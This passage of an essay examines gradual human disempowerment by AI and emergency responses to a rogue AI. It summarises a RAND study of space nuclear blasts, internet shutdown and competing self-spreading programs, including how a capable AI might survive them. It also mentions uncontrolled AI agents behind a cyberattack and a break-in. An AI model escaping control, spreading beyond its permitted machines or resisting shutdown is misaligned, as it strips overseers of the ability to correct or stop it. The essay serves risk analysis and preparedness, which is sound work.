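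Each step toward an irreversible failure may be easy to reverse. Suppose a country has 100 hospitals, and one a month starts relying on AI to read its scans. Any hospital that changes its mind in the first year can hire radiologists from the 88 or more that still employ them. After nine years, no hospital has radiologists to spare, and the medical schools have stopped training new ones. Each hospital could have reversed its choice at the time, but together the hospitals eliminated the staff they would need to switch back.

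People can also lose the bargaining power they would need to object. Dock workers who can shut down a port have a say in how it introduces machines. Once machines load 90% of the cargo, a strike delays only the other 10%, and the workers have little power to resist the next change.

A government that raises most of its money from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. If most of its money came from a few AI companies, it would have more reason to please those companies. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil money neglect their citizens. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers may spend some of the savings on lobbying against rules that would protect jobs.

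Shu and Wei describe a similar process inside organisations. Managers send work to whichever person or system does it well at the lowest cost. Colleagues then arrange their own work around that system, which makes it more useful and brings it more work. The humans who approve its decisions remain formally responsible, but tracing a decision back to any one of them becomes harder.

AI companies may be furthest along this path. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this and three other items on the list were ordinary business. Each task may well be ordinary, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the process to look ordinary to the people involved in it.

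In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risk, a sudden takeover by a powerful system, with "accumulative" risk, which builds up from smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. A society could survive each of these harms alone, but together they weaken it until a shock it would once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

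In Kasirzadeh's account, a disaster that everyone notices eventually happens, whereas gradual disempowerment might never include one. Both accounts imply that an operator can't judge recoverability by looking at one failure at a time. Paz (2025) adds in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that a rule's timing can matter as much as its content, because markets and routines become difficult or impossible to change once people have built on them.

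### Doubts about the slow route

Critics doubt that people would let this happen if their AI systems did what they wanted. Someone with a loyal and very capable assistant could ask whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. But a warning isn't enough if the person would lose out by acting on it alone. A factory owner may learn that replacing all the workers will leave the town poorer and still do it, because a competitor that replaces its own workers can charge less. The owner would need an agreement with the competitor or a law that bound them both, and AI might help them negotiate one.

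Another objection is that plenty of people, such as pensioners in many countries, have rights and incomes although the economy doesn't depend on their work. Pensioners also vote, so usefulness isn't the only source of power. But their example may not show what would happen if nearly everyone were in the same position, since today's pensioners live among workers whose taxes pay for their pensions and who expect to retire too.

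In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI fully, as they did with electricity. They also expect people to keep control of AI as their jobs change, and they favour making society more resilient over trying to prevent a speculative catastrophe. If they are right about the speed, people will have more time to notice growing dependence. But dependence is also easier to ignore when it grows slowly, and in the hospital example it took nine years to develop.

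The theory's weakest point is that it is hard to say what would count against it. Almost any use of AI can look like a step towards disempowerment, and most past inventions that replaced human work left people better off. Several measurements could help to distinguish harmless reliance from the dangerous sort:

- The cost of going back. Once a year, an organisation can estimate what it would take to work without AI for a month, and test the estimate with a drill. If replacing a radiologist takes six years of training and the last people able to teach one will retire in five, the point of no return has already passed.
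- Whether people still overrule the AI. A low rate might mean that the AI is good or that nobody is checking, so the organisation needs to plant errors and see how many its staff reject.
- What happens after a warning. Regulators could record how often a serious complaint leads someone to restrict or withdraw an AI system, and how long this takes.
- How much governments depend on people. Statistics offices can follow the share of national income that goes to wages, and the share of tax that comes from them.

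None of these would prove the theory, since wages can fall as a share of income for many reasons. A rising cost of going back, combined with fewer successful attempts, would be much stronger evidence than any one figure. If the cost stayed level while AI use grew, that would count against the theory.

Shu and Wei propose that AI systems should not be able to make irreversible decisions, directly control critical resources such as weapons or large computing centres, or expand their own abilities or permissions without outside approval. They offer a proof that humans remain in charge if all three limits hold. The proof comes close to assuming its conclusion, since a system under these limits is, almost by definition, not in charge. They acknowledge that the hard part is maintaining the limits when every exception would save somebody time or money.

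### Last-resort measures

Governments might still try to regain control of an AI system that had spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, examines three extreme measures that the United States could in principle attempt alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI threatens huge numbers of people and that smaller measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, would not be enough.

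| Measure | Time needed | What it would cost | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics on the ground | Immediate in each area, but with gaps between explosions | Power, communications and computing across whole regions, and possibly a nuclear war | Buildings protect equipment, and nobody can know the effect without trying it |
| Shutting down the internet | About a day for one method to have most of its effect; too long to be useful for a complete physical shutdown | Severe disruption to finance, public safety, industry and government | The network has many owners and routes, and a capable AI might find ways around the gaps |
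| Specialised AI programs that spread and compete with the rogue AI or remove it | Unknown, because the idea is still speculative | Disruption to the computers they enter, and perhaps a second system out of control | A sophisticated AI might defeat them |

The nuclear option is the most destructive and perhaps the least certain to work. Vermeer roughly estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to strongly affect a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for the start of a war. An AI with shielded equipment or good backups might also recover sooner than the people trying to stop it, who would have lost much of their own power and communications.

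An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise that work without the internet. Many of the organisations they needed help from would be in other countries, so even a government willing to act alone would probably need months of negotiation beforehand.

Vermeer likens releasing programs that compete with a rogue AI for computing power to introducing a pest into an ecosystem. In 1935, for example, Australia released cane toads to eat the beetles damaging its sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and have since spread across much of the country's north. People would need a reliable way to stop a program designed to spread by itself, and they would have lacked one for the original AI.

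All three measures could themselves do irreversible harm, so a government would have to be very sure of its diagnosis before using one. Vermeer concludes that none is likely to be reliable or effective, and that the lack of good options makes prevention more important. The paper is a preliminary study of only three options and calls for research into others.

Diagnosing a failure could take days when the response is urgent. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it only in the second round, set about a week later. Identifying who or what was responsible emerged as a key need, because other countries' responses would depend on it. In July, OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

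In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. They recommend that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control, that employees have a protected way to report one, and that developers practise escalating an alarm.

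This preparation would take months and cost very little compared with any measure in the table. A government could begin by requiring developers to call a named office, day or night, if they find an agent running on machines they don't control and can't stop it within, say, an hour. The office would get some false alarms and learn from them how long it takes to identify which company's agents are involved.
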